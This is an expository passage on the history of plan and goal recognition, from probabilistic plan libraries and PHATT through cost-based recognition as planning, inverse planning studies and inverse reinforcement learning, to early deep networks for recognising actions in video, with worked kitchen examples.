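P(fried breakfast | pan) / P(fried breakfast) ≈ 1 + *E* / P(pan)

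where P(pan) is the prior probability that an arbitrary object is a frying pan. When *E* is far below P(pan), the pan changes almost nothing, as in life. When the two are equal, the pan doubles the probability of a fried breakfast, and when *E* is ten times as large it multiplies it by eleven.

*E* should be higher in stories because authors tend to mention objects that their characters use. If an object with a part in the plan is *k* times as likely to be mentioned as an arbitrary object, then by Bayes' rule a mention makes the object *k* times as likely to have a part in the plan. A recogniser set up for stories would therefore infer plans too readily from camera input, because a camera records the pan whether or not it has a part in the plan.

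The obvious objection to this approach was that the probabilities were hard to obtain. A network needs a prior probability for every plan and a probability table for every link. Charniak and Goldman admitted in 1989 that they would have liked to collect statistics but had "no idea how to go about doing this". Carroll and Charniak did define what the probabilities should be. For example, the prior for supermarket shopping was the share of supermarket-shopping plans among all the plans that explain a large collection of stories. However, someone would have to write out the explanation of every story before the plans could be counted.

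Carroll and Charniak argued in their defence that rough priors might be good enough, because correct explanations usually scored at least ten times as high as wrong ones. This is a fair argument if a program only has to pick the best of a few candidates, but it helps less if the program has to decide whether it is sure enough to interrupt somebody.

### Counting what players did

Adventure games offered a way to estimate the probabilities, because a game can record everything its players do. Albrecht, Nicholson and Zukerman (1998), in *Knowledge acquisition for goal prediction in a multi-user adventure game*, used a text-based game with many simultaneous players, 20 quests and more than 4,700 locations. The logs contained over 7,200 different actions. They also recorded when a player completed a quest, which labelled the actions leading up to it, so nobody had to guess the player's goal afterwards.

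The researchers used dynamic belief networks, which repeat the same few variables for each step in time and link each step to the next. They compared four structures:

- The main model linked the player's quest, action and location.
- The independent model dropped the direct link between action and location.
- The action model left out locations.
- The location model left out actions.

Training was mostly counting, for instance how often players on a given quest followed one action with another. The trained network updated the probability of each quest after every move, and could also predict the player's next action and location. The researchers reported high predictive accuracy, though the records were noisy and most combinations of action and location were rare.

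This answered the objection about the source of the probabilities without using a plan library, but the network recognised only goals, not plans. A new quest also required new recordings, whereas a person can add a recipe to a plan library before anybody has followed it. Few settings outside games signal when somebody has achieved a goal.

### Drivers and people in buildings

The same action can mean different things in different circumstances. In *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, Pynadath and Wellman (1995) wanted a recogniser to start from how a driver chooses a manoeuvre, including the state of the highway at that moment. By 2000 they had turned this idea into a kind of grammar.

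Vilain had already compared plans to sentences. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule for expanding a symbol has a probability, so the grammar describes how likely each sequence of actions is. Pynadath and Wellman, in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, give a small example for a three-lane, one-way highway:

- Drive → Stay, then Drive
- Drive → Left, then Drive
- Drive → Right, then Drive
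- Drive → Pass, then Drive
- Drive → Exit
- Pass → Left, then Right
- Pass → Right, then Left

In an ordinary grammar, the probability of "Left" would always be the same, even for a car already in the left lane. Pynadath and Wellman made each probability depend on the current state. The state includes the positions and speeds of the cars, as well as the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness, which a camera cannot record.

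A car that moves left may just be changing lanes, or it may be halfway through passing. If a slow car is ahead and the driver probably likes to go faster, passing becomes more likely, and the recogniser should predict that the car will move right again soon. If the driver's exit is close, passing becomes less likely, but the grammar still allows for it because drivers sometimes fail to notice their exit.

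Standard parsers were unsuitable for this because they need the complete sequence, and a driver wants to predict what the next car will do. General algorithms for dynamic networks could handle an unfinished sequence but took minutes, which is too long on a highway. Pynadath and Wellman aimed to get answers in seconds by summarising everything observed so far in a compact set of current beliefs. Their full traffic model had 14 kinds of plan, 7 kinds of action, 15 features of the state and 40 rules. One can translate such a model into an ordinary grammar if the number of states is finite, but with ten states and rules of at most two symbols, the grammar could have a thousand times as many rules.

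The approach has the same weakness as Vilain's parsing. Every rule fixes the order of its parts, so a plan whose five steps can be done in any order needs 120 versions. The grammar also cannot properly represent an agent doing two things at once. Pynadath and Wellman worked around this for steering and accelerating by alternating them, but that only works if the two don't affect each other.

*Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2002) addressed the further problem that the recogniser may not know exactly where the agent is. In a hidden Markov model, a situation that the observer cannot see changes step by step with known probabilities, and each step produces a noisy clue. The abstract hidden Markov model adds a hierarchy of policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation until some stopping point. For example, "leave the building" might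 select "go to the stairs", which in turn selects a step to the left.

Recognition is easy if the observer knows the agent's true position at every moment and when each policy starts and ends. Sometimes the endings can be worked out from the positions. For example, if every low-level policy is a way of crossing a particular region, it ends when the agent leaves that region. Outside such cases, Bui and colleagues considered the two assumptions too restrictive to be useful, so they combined sampling with exact calculation. Their algorithm makes many guesses about where the agent has been and which policies have ended, and for each guess it calculates the policies' probabilities exactly.

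They tried the system on footage from several surveillance cameras, so it was among the few recognisers of the period to bridge the gap Kautz had described between perception and inference. However, it relied on people's positions on the floor, which are much easier to extract from video than what someone's hands are doing to a lump of dough.

### Actions that have not happened yet

Robert Goldman later moved to Honeywell, where he, Christopher Geib and Christopher Miller wanted to help operators follow emergency procedures in industrial plants. An operator may work on several procedures at once and switch between them. The group also saw that neither Kautz's theory nor the networks for stories could represent the fact that an action had not happened yet, so neither could be used to infer anything from its absence.

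Their solution was to model the agent carrying out plans:

1. The agent adopts one or more goals, perhaps because of the circumstances.
2. For each goal, the agent chooses one of the methods in the plan library.
3. Every action whose earlier steps are complete goes into the pending set, the set of actions that the agent could do next.
4. The agent picks one pending action and does it. In the simplest version, all pending actions are equally likely.
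5. That action leaves the pending set, any actions it has made possible enter, and the agent picks again.

Goldman and colleagues' model requires only three kinds of probability: those of adopting a goal, choosing a method and picking an action. Working backwards from the observed actions then gives the probability of each goal. They also dropped Kautz's strict division between End events and steps. In their model, an operator may check the temperature as part of a plan to raise it, or just because he has nothing else to do.

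One of their examples uses letters for the actions, but it can be restated with Alice in her kitchen. To make cereal, she takes out the milk, takes a bowl and pours the flakes. To make cocoa, she takes out the milk, heats it and stirs in the powder. She adopts each goal with probability one half, independently of the other, and taking out the milk once is enough for both.

| | Cereal only | Cocoa only | Both |
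|---|---|---|---|
| Before she does anything | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After the milk | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the bowl comes next | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| After the bowl | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The first row omits the 1/4 chance that Alice wants neither cereal nor cocoa. The milk rules that out, and the three remaining cases stay equally likely because the milk is the only possible first action in each. Cereal and cocoa now each have a probability of 2/3. If Alice wants only cereal, the bowl is the only pending action. If she wants both, she was equally likely to heat the milk, so the column for both gets a factor of 1/2. Multiplying and rescaling gives the last row.

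Her taking a bowl reduces the probability of cocoa from 2/3 to 1/3. Taking a bowl does not conflict with making cocoa, but it used up a turn in which she could have started heating the milk. The flakes should come next with probability 5/6, since they are certain to if she wants only cereal and have an even chance if she wants both.

Now suppose the robot fetches the bowl for her. This action is no evidence of what Alice wants, so the probability of cereal stays at 2/3. But the bowl is now on the table, so she can pour the flakes, and the probability that she does this next is 1/2. Goldman and colleagues took this treatment of interventions from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Without it, a robot that guessed cereal and fetched the bowl would treat its own action as evidence that the guess was right.

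The effect of waiting is stronger in a longer example set on a space station. An operator opens a panel and starts a generator. These could be both steps of a plan to increase electrical power, or the first two steps of a three-step plan to increase oxygen, which ends with switching on an oxygen generator. The operator then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat.

| Latest action | More power | More oxygen |
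|---|---|---|
| Starts the generator | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Checks the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Turns up the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The probabilities in the two columns can add up to more than one because the operator may have both goals. The last two actions have nothing to do with power or oxygen. The goal of more oxygen becomes less likely because the operator has twice passed up the chance to finish that plan.

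The strength of the evidence from a delay depends on step 4, which assumes that the agent picks at random among pending actions. The delay is much stronger evidence if the agent always finishes one job before starting another, because she would have switched on the oxygen at once. If she lets the generator warm up first, it is hardly evidence at all. The group noted that the model could use other rules for picking actions. But the model did not represent the state of the world, so an action's only effect was to change which actions could follow.

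### PHATT

The 1999 paper did not offer an efficient algorithm. Geib and Goldman developed one called PHATT, the Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker, and *A probabilistic plan recognition algorithm based on plan tree grammars* (Geib and Goldman, 2009) describes it in full. The name reflects an interest in attackers on computer networks, who may pursue several goals and interleave the steps toward them.

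In PHATT an explanation is a collection of partly completed plans, one for each goal, that together account for all the actions so far. Each plan is a tree with the goal at the top, subgoals below it and actions at the bottom. For every new observation, the algorithm goes through its current explanations and does the following:

1. It checks whether the action is in the explanation's pending set. For each place where the action fits, it makes a copy of the explanation and extends the tree there, from an unfinished subgoal down to the action.
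2. It checks which goals have plans that can begin with this action. For each such plan, it makes another copy and adds the new plan to it.
3. It drops the old explanation, since the copies have replaced it. If the action fits nowhere, there are no copies and that line of explanation ends.
4. It works out the new pending set for each copy.

The weight of an explanation *E* for observations *O* follows from the model of the agent:

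P(*E*, *O*) = (product of the priors of its goals) × (product of the probabilities of the chosen methods) × (product of 1/*n* over the observed actions)

where *n* is the size of the pending set at the moment of each action. The last part explains why a goal loses ground while the agent ignores it, since its next action keeps the pending set large. To find the probability of a goal, PHATT adds up the weights of all explanations that include it and divides by the total weight of all explanations.

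This calculation is exact only if the algorithm has every explanation, and there can be many. Suppose that tea, coffee and cocoa all start with taking a mug, and that Alice has guests. Each mug might be for any of the three drinks, so there are 3⁵ = 243 explanations after five mugs and 59,049 after ten. If she then puts the kettle on, the water might be for any mug that an explanation assigns to tea or coffee, which multiplies the number again. Kautz's rule that each action continues the latest plan would prevent this growth, but only by ruling out the interleaved plans that PHATT was meant to handle.

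Geib and Goldman's group later reduced the time spent on each explanation by storing only the unfinished edge of each tree, but this did not remove the ambiguity about what the mugs are for. Geib went further in *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition* by borrowing an idea from linguistics. Each plan has a "head", a key action, much as a verb is the head of a sentence. A recogniser can put off forming a hypothesis about a plan until it observes the head. If the head of making tea is putting the tea in the pot, ten mugs no longer produce thousands of explanations. But the recogniser also has no hypothesis about what Alice is doing while she takes out the mugs, which is when a robot could be most useful.

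### Help systems and plan corpora

People had been building plan recognition applications all along. Blaylock lists several, beginning with programs from the early 1980s that monitored the commands people typed. One of them, WIZARD, detected when a user copied a file and then deleted the original, and suggested the rename command. Other applications offered help with email, kept track of speakers' aims for a translation system, or inferred an enemy's plans from the movements of ships and aircraft. It was less clear that plan recognition suited teaching software because, as one researcher cited by Blaylock pointed out, students trying to solve a problem may not have a plan at all.

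Microsoft's Lumiere project, which Eric Horvitz and colleagues started in 1993, was the attempt that came closest to a mass audience. They first ran experiments in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched the screen and typed advice. The experts believed they had to guess what each person needed. From these sessions the researchers learned which signs matter, such as opening one menu after another without choosing anything, or pausing after a burst of activity. They built a Bayesian network that combined such signs with the words of a user's question and a profile of the user's skills to estimate what the user was trying to do and whether they would welcome help.

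The Office Assistant, the animated paperclip in Office 97, came out of this work but left out much of the research. It used Bayesian methods to interpret typed questions, but it considered only a few recent actions and kept no lasting profile of the user. Microsoft did not ship the part of Lumiere that weighed the benefit of offering help against the disruption it would cause, and instead used fairly simple rules to decide when the character should appear with a tip. Most people remember the Assistant for those uninvited appearances. Their unpopularity is therefore poor evidence against Lumiere's network, though it does show that correctly guessing a user's goal is of little use if the help comes at the wrong moment.

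Nate Blaylock and James Allen, at Rochester, took the statistical approach to new kinds of data. Their recognisers learned from a corpus of action sequences labelled with goals. In the simplest version, the probability of an action depends only on the goal and the action before it. The recogniser multiplies these probabilities along the sequence, multiplies the result by the goal's prior, and ranks the goals. A later version had a layer for each level of a plan, so that it could recognise subgoals as well. They used two corpora:

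| | Linux | Monroe |
|---|---|---|
| Source | People typing commands | Plans from a planning program |
| Sequences | 457 | 5,000 |
| Kinds of goal | 19 | 10 |
| Kinds of action | 43 | 30 |
| Average actions per sequence | 6.1 | 9.5 |

For the Linux corpus, the researchers gave people a goal, such as finding a file of a certain description, and recorded the commands they typed. The method was slow, produced an average of only 24 sequences per kind of goal, and recorded no subgoals. The Monroe corpus, named after the county around Rochester, came from a program that planned responses to emergencies, such as clearing a road or getting an injured person to hospital. Because a program made the plans, every subgoal had a correct label, in structures up to nine levels deep. But a planner does not get distracted or mistype commands, so success on Monroe is weaker evidence that a system can recognize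 people's plans.

Blaylock and Allen also insisted that a recogniser should identify the goal early in the sequence of actions, as well as compute quickly. Even an answer computed in a millisecond is of no use to a helper if it comes after the last action. They therefore measured whether the recogniser settled on the right goal before the sequence ended and, if so, how far through.

Sandra Carberry, who had built the student adviser in the 1980s, surveyed the field in 2001. She judged that serious problems still kept plan recognition out of large, real-world applications, and organised her discussion around ambiguity, robustness and the representation of domain knowledge. Blaylock made similar complaints about dialogue systems that year: they ran too slowly on large libraries, were hard to move to a new domain, and had no good way to recover from a wrong guess.

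By 2001 probability had helped most with ambiguity, because a recogniser could now rank explanations that logic had left equal. It had helped less with robustness, since, like Kautz's recogniser, a Bayesian one still mistakes a plan that is not in its library for one that is. The knowledge problem had, if anything, grown, because many systems now needed probabilities as well as a library. PHATT and the Monroe corpus came after Carberry's survey, and both still depended on handwritten descriptions of how people achieve each goal. In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner proposed replacing the library with a domain model and a planner.

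## Inferring goals by computing what each goal would cost, 2009 to 2020

In 1995, Neal Lesh and Oren Etzioni built a recogniser that used a model of actions instead of a plan library. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, the early systems of this sort relied on their own graph algorithms. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), also did without a plan library, but they could reuse the fast general-purpose planners that other researchers had since developed.

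They could still express everything that a library could. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016), written in 2009, showed that even a library in which a recipe contains itself can be converted into a domain model.

### Keeping only the goals that fit

The 2009 method assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and so follows a plan with the lowest possible cost, which is usually the number of actions. It keeps a candidate goal if at least one of that goal's lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the order they were observed.

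In one of the paper's examples, six lettered blocks are stacked in the order S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. An agent is rearranging them to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions, but only "tray" can be spelled in 14 with a plan that includes those three. Picking T up from the table is a wasted move for "year", which has no T, and for "yeast", where T belongs at the bottom.

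The exact calculation took 20 to 24 minutes per problem with about 20 candidate words. A shortcut that estimates plans without searching for them took less than 0.4 seconds, and its answers overlapped with the exact ones by 74% to 94%. On a navigation task, the two methods agreed completely once the recogniser was given 30% of the actions. But when it was given only 10% of the actions in the word task, even the exact method left about ten of the 20 words as candidates.

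A worse problem was that the 2009 method could rule out every goal if the agent made one unnecessary move. In their 2010 paper, Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a walker on an 11 by 11 grid with six possible destinations. The walker's route is not part of a shortest path to any of them, so the method rules out all six, including the right one.

### From a filter to a probability

The 2010 method ranks goals instead of ruling them out. For each goal G and observations O, a planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between them is

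Δ = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O)

Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent is exponentially less likely to choose a plan the more it costs. The probability of the observations is then proportional to e^(−β × cost with O), and the probability of not getting them is proportional to e^(−β × cost without O). Since the two probabilities must add up to one, the likelihood is

P(O | G) = e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

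Bayes' rule combines this with the prior probability of the goal.

Suppose Alice wants either cereal or coffee, and a robot sees her walk to the pantry. She keeps a box of cereal there, and the only other box is in her car, slightly further away. The coffee is next to the coffee machine, so going to the pantry would be a detour if she wanted coffee. The costs below are invented, β is 1, and the two goals are equally likely before the robot sees her move.

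| | Cereal | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan that includes the pantry | 8 | 12 |
| Cheapest plan that avoids the pantry | 10 | 8 |
| Δ | −2 | 4 |
| Likelihood of the walk to the pantry | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Posterior | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Alice would have to want coffee about 49 times as often as cereal for the two to come out level.

The constant β represents how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. If β is 0, the agent ignores cost, every likelihood is one half, and the observations provide no evidence about the goal. If β is 0.1, the probability of cereal in the example is only 0.58. If β is very large, the method behaves almost like the 2009 filter. The observer cannot see β, so someone has to choose or estimate it.

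Ramírez and Geffner explain why they did not use the seemingly simpler comparison suggested in the 2009 paper, between the optimal plan that includes the observations and the optimal plan overall. Suppose an agent that cannot move diagonally takes one step up, and its three possible destinations are straight above it, above and to the left, and above and to the right. The step lies on a shortest path to all three, so the simpler comparison cannot separate them. But an agent heading straight up would have needed a longer path to avoid the step, whereas an agent heading to either of the other destinations could have started sideways without lengthening its path. The step is therefore better evidence for the destination straight above.

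On the grid with the indirect walker, the method first favours three of the wrong destinations. After six steps, following the observed path costs about 3.2 more than avoiding it if the destination is A, and 0.8 more if it is C. With β at 1, the likelihood of the observed path is 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C. After 11 steps, only the true destination, E, remains probable.

The formula is an approximation because it considers only the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If a goal has four lowest-cost plans and only one includes the observed action, the likelihood should be about a quarter, but the formula gives one half. Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when the best plan of each kind is unique or when the two kinds differ in cost. But many household tasks have steps that people can do in any order, so they have many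 plans of equal cost.

Ramírez and Geffner compute the two costs with an unmodified planner by adding a marker to the domain model for each observed action. A marker switches on when the agent performs its action, but only if the previous marker is already on. The first cost is that of a plan that reaches the goal with the last marker on, and the second is that of a plan that reaches it with the last marker off.

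They tested the method in six domains, including the hacker attacks and kitchen activities that other researchers had described with plan libraries. The table compares an optimal planner with a greedy one that stops at the first plan it finds. In both cases, the recogniser had 30% of the actions. Each row is an average over 15 problems, and a tie for first place counts as correct.

| Domain | Candidate goals | Optimal: seconds | Optimal: correct | Greedy: seconds | Greedy: correct |
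|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from blocks | 20 | 1,269 | 100% | 53 | 50% |
| Carrying keys on a grid | 7.5 | 155 | 100% | 5.4 | 100% |
| Computer intrusion | 15 | 73 | 100% | 4.1 | 100% |
| Deliveries | 10 | 1,072 | 100% | 4.6 | 87% |
| Student on a campus | 2 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.7 | 80% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 145 | 93% | 0.7 | 93% |

The perfect score for words is less impressive than it looks, because on average 3.25 words tied for first place. With the greedy planner, the recogniser did badly on words, and it never ranked the true word first when given a tenth of the actions. This is probably because Δ is a small difference between two costs, so a planner that overshoots one of them by a few steps can reverse its sign. A third planner searched for up to four minutes and kept its best plans. With it, the recogniser was right as often as with the optimal planner in every domain except the first,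 where it did worse only when given a tenth of the actions.

The approach also handles joint goals well. If "coffee and cereal" is one of the candidates, the planner will find that one trip to the fridge serves both, whereas a plan library has only separate recipes and no general way to merge them. But the method requires that actions have deterministic effects and that both the agent and the observer know the initial state completely.

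### How people judge the goals of moving figures

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked whether people infer goals by similar reasoning. There was already evidence that infants between six and 12 months old do something similar, since they expect even a simple moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal, including after the obstacles change. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had proposed a Bayesian model of goal inference in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), and in the 2009 study they compared several models with people's judgements in detail.

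In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The researchers told the viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longest version of each path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien, some of which passed through the same out-of-the-way spot. They then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

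All the models assume that the alien chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where a move's value is higher when the expected cost of reaching the goal is lower. β has the same role as in Ramírez and Geffner's formula but applies to single moves rather than whole plans. The models differ in what they count as a goal. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

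| Model | What it assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2 | The goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3 | The alien may have a stop to make on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H | The goal is whatever the latest move points to | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Model H is a crude rule of thumb that ignores the earlier path, but it did almost as well as M2 in the first experiment because the latest move pointed to the goal in most of the animations. M2 did better when an alien walked around the wall although there was a gap, and then moved in a direction that suited A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien going to B would have used the gap, while H gave the two about the same rating. People were considering a route that the alien could have taken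 but did not, and Δ takes that route into account through the cost without the observations.

The third experiment is the strongest evidence against H. Larger detours, and detours repeated from different starting points, were stronger evidence for a stop on the way. M3 reproduced both effects. M1 always predicted the direct route, and M2 could not predict a repeat because it treated each detour as a change of mind.

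No single model matched people's judgements best in all three experiments, but in each one the best match was also the model that best explained the aliens' movements. Viewers may therefore choose a type of goal to suit what they see. This was the researchers' answer to the concern that they could always find a model to fit. A more serious limitation is that the mazes were simple and the instructions had already established that the dots had goals. The correlations also measure agreement with other observers, not how often people are right about somebody's goal.

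Meneguzzi and Pereira write that Ramírez and Geffner borrowed the idea from Baker and colleagues, but Ramírez and Geffner describe the two projects as independent. The methods suit different problems. The maze models require a stored value for every action in every state for every goal, and an unbroken record of moves from the start. That is feasible for a maze of 153 squares, but a kitchen with dozens of objects has far too many states. Ramírez and Geffner's planner searches only for the plans it needs and can handle gaps in the record.

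### Recovering a reward instead of a goal

Baker and colleagues also described their approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward for each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addressed the reverse problem of finding the reward from optimal behaviour. Two of its three algorithms require the agent's complete policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. The third works from a limited number of observed paths, which is all that an observer normally has.

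Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every action earns nothing, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms therefore need a further criterion for choosing among rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

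This is harmless for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs about as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never finds that reward. A robot could use such a method to drive as well as its teacher, but could not rely on it to work out where the teacher is going.

A goal can be written as a very simple reward. In the maze models, the alien receives a penalty for each move until it reaches its goal, and none after that. Goal recognition then amounts to choosing from a short list of rewards, and a few moves may be enough to do this. Inverse reinforcement learning usually searches a much larger set of rewards, so it needs to observe more behaviour. But it can represent preferences that no single end state captures, such as a driver's dislike of motorways. According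 to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learned reward can also transfer to another agent, and is still a useful starting point if that agent's circumstances are slightly different.

The assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely became common here too. It is part of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called the most popular version at the time.

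### Making recognition faster

Ramírez and Geffner's method runs a planner twice for every candidate goal. If a robot has to update its answer after each action it observes, it must repeat these runs each time. With 10 goals and 20 observed actions, the planner runs 400 times.

Mor Vered and Gal Kaminka reduced the number of planner runs in 2017. Their recogniser first plans once for each goal from the starting point. After each observation, it plans from the agent's current position, adds the cost of the path so far, and compares the total with the cost of the original plan. By Meneguzzi and Pereira's count, this takes at most 210 runs in the same example. It can take as few as ten, because the recogniser can skip planning when the agent's latest move matches an existing plan, and can drop a goal once the agent seems to have turned away from it. Dropping goals is risky if the agent later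 turns back, as a shopper might if she left her purse at home.

For navigation, Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardiña found a way to ignore most of the path. Suppose a walker starts ten minutes from the station and six from the park, and is now at a corner four minutes from the station and seven from the park. The time she has already spent walking is the same whichever place she is going to, so it cannot change the ranking. The ranking depends on how her distance from each place has changed, and the station is now six minutes closer than at the start while the park is one minute further away. A program can calculate the walking time from every point on a map to every destination in advance, then look up the walker's position. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, this gave similar results to the original method in less than half the time. It works because a walker's position on a map is enough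 to summarize her progress, and tasks like cooking have no such simple summary.

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) presents a recogniser that uses landmarks instead of running a planner. A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include. For instance, before a robot arm can put block A on block B, it must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top of it. The recogniser extracts the landmarks of each goal once, then checks which ones the agent has achieved.

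Their first heuristic scores a goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved. Their second gives more weight to landmarks that few other goals share. Suppose a landmark's weight is one divided by the number of goals that have it. If cereal requires milk, a bowl and flakes, and white coffee requires milk, a mug, ground beans and brewed coffee, then milk has a weight of one half and everything else has a weight of one.

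| Alice has taken out | Cereal, share | Coffee, share | Cereal, weighted | Coffee, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Milk and a bowl | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

After the milk, cereal leads only because it has fewer landmarks, which is not a good reason to prefer it. Weighting shrinks the lead in absolute terms but does not remove it. The recogniser can allow for near ties by returning every goal whose score is within a chosen threshold of the best.

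Pereira and colleagues report that their heuristics are much faster than earlier methods and at least comparable in accuracy, often better. They also use landmarks to discard unlikely goals before a slower method ranks the rest. But landmarks leave out much of the evidence that plan costs provide. In the pantry example, every plan for cereal must include either the pantry or the car. A recogniser can store that as an either-or landmark, but it doesn't use the fact that the car is further away, or that the pantry is a detour for somebody who wants coffee.

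In 2016, Shirin Sohrabi, Anton Riabov and Octavian Udrea had a planner find a set of the lowest-cost plans, known as the top-k plans, rather than just one, and estimated each goal's probability from the probabilities of its plans. This reduces the error that arises when a goal has several equally good plans. Their method combines all the candidate goals into one planning problem and allows a plan to leave some observations unexplained. It rates a goal as more probable if the goal's plans have low costs and account for most of the observations, so one false reading from a camera need not rule out the true goal.

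A later method estimates costs with linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a total under a set of constraints. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, from 2024, extends work that its authors began in 2021. There is one unknown for each action, which is the number of times a plan uses it. If *Y* stands for that number, the either-or landmark for cereal becomes

*Y*(flakes from pantry) + *Y*(flakes from car) ≥ 1

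Further constraints require the plan to include the observed actions. The program then finds the lowest total cost that satisfies them all. It is fast because it ignores the order of the actions and allows fractions of an action, such as half a trip to the pantry. The result can therefore be lower than the true cost, but never higher. For each goal, the recogniser compares the estimates with and without the observations, and it favours the goals whose estimates the observations raise least. To handle noise, it can ignore a specified share of the observations.

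The researchers found that additional constraints raised the estimates for wrong goals more than those for right ones, making them easier to tell apart. They also proposed a fairer reference answer for agents that waste effort. Suppose an agent takes seven steps to reach a goal that is three steps away. Another goal is also three steps away, but a plan for it that includes the observed actions would take nine. The reference answer contains every goal for which the agent would have wasted no more effort than it actually did, so it includes the first goal and excludes the second.

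### People are not optimal planners

The main objection to this approach is that people do not plan optimally. They forget things, follow habits and act on false beliefs. But a recogniser that computes plans has to favour efficient ones to some degree. Every goal has infinitely many plans, since Alice could walk round the table any number of times before pouring her cereal. Without such a preference, almost anything she did would be consistent with almost any goal.

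Ramírez and Geffner's own answer was to lower β, which allows for more mistakes. This works well enough if the mistakes are random, but habits are not random. Suppose Alice always fetches her favourite coffee from the pantry, although there is a jar next to the machine. With the costs in the example and β at 1, a recogniser will assign a 98% probability to cereal every morning. Lowering β reduces that error, but also makes the recogniser less confident when she behaves efficiently. A higher prior for coffee would help a little, but recognisers usually assumed equal priors.

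Baker and colleagues explained some detours better by allowing for the agent to have a more complicated goal. In their first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted people's judgements best with β at 0.5, and the model with changing goals did so with β at 2, because the aliens looked less erratic once their goals could change. Since some series of stops will fit any path, added stops could explain any detour. The models therefore give a goal with an extra stop a lower prior, so that the stop is worth including only if it explains a substantial or repeated detour.

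Some apparent mistakes are sensible given what the agent knows. For example, a guest who doesn't know where the bowls are may open three cupboards to find one. In 2011, Ramírez and Geffner extended their approach to agents who are uncertain about the state of the world.

In 2019 Masters and Sardiña proposed estimating how rational an agent is from its behaviour so far, and adjusting the probabilities of its possible goals to match. If the agent has been wandering about, the observer should draw weaker conclusions from its next turn. This also offers some protection against an agent that takes odd routes to mislead the observer. Landmark methods do not assume rationality, because they rely on steps that any plan for a goal must include, such as getting the flakes into the bowl.

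These are reasonable replies, but the experiments did little to test them on human behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner took their observations from computed plans, which were optimal in four of the six domains in 2010. The aliens in the mazes followed paths that the researchers had designed, and the people in those experiments only observed them. The results are good evidence that people interpret others as roughly rational, at least in mazes, but they provide hardly any evidence that people behave rationally enough for a planner to predict what they do.

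Some regularities in behaviour also have nothing to do with cost, such as the link between drinking beer and going to the toilet in Wilken and colleagues' example, so no value of β can capture them. Someone has to add these links to the model, or a system has to learn them from examples. Neural networks that learned from examples were already beating cost-based recognisers on some synthetic tests by 2019.

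## How deep learning came to recognise short actions in video, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 a convolutional network won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin, and researchers soon tried similar networks on video. The task was a simple form of activity recognition, in which the network receives a clip a few seconds long and picks one label from a fixed list. Accuracy on the most popular test rose from 44.5% in 2012 to 98% in 2017, which made progress in goal recognition look slow.

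*UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) introduced a test made of 13,320 YouTube clips showing 101 actions, such as playing the violin, mopping a floor and diving off a cliff. About half of the actions are sports. The clips last 7.2 seconds on average and total 27 hours. A standard method of the time, which used no neural network, scored 44.5% on the test. It found points where the picture changed sharply, sorted the patches around them into 4,000 types, and counted how often each type occurred.

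### One network for pictures and one for motion

The first deep networks for video were disappointing. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues trained one on stacks of consecutive frames from about a million sports videos. It reached 65.4% accuracy on the UCF101 benchmark, when the best methods with hand-designed features reached about 88%. The network did about as well with single frames, so it had probably learned little about motion.

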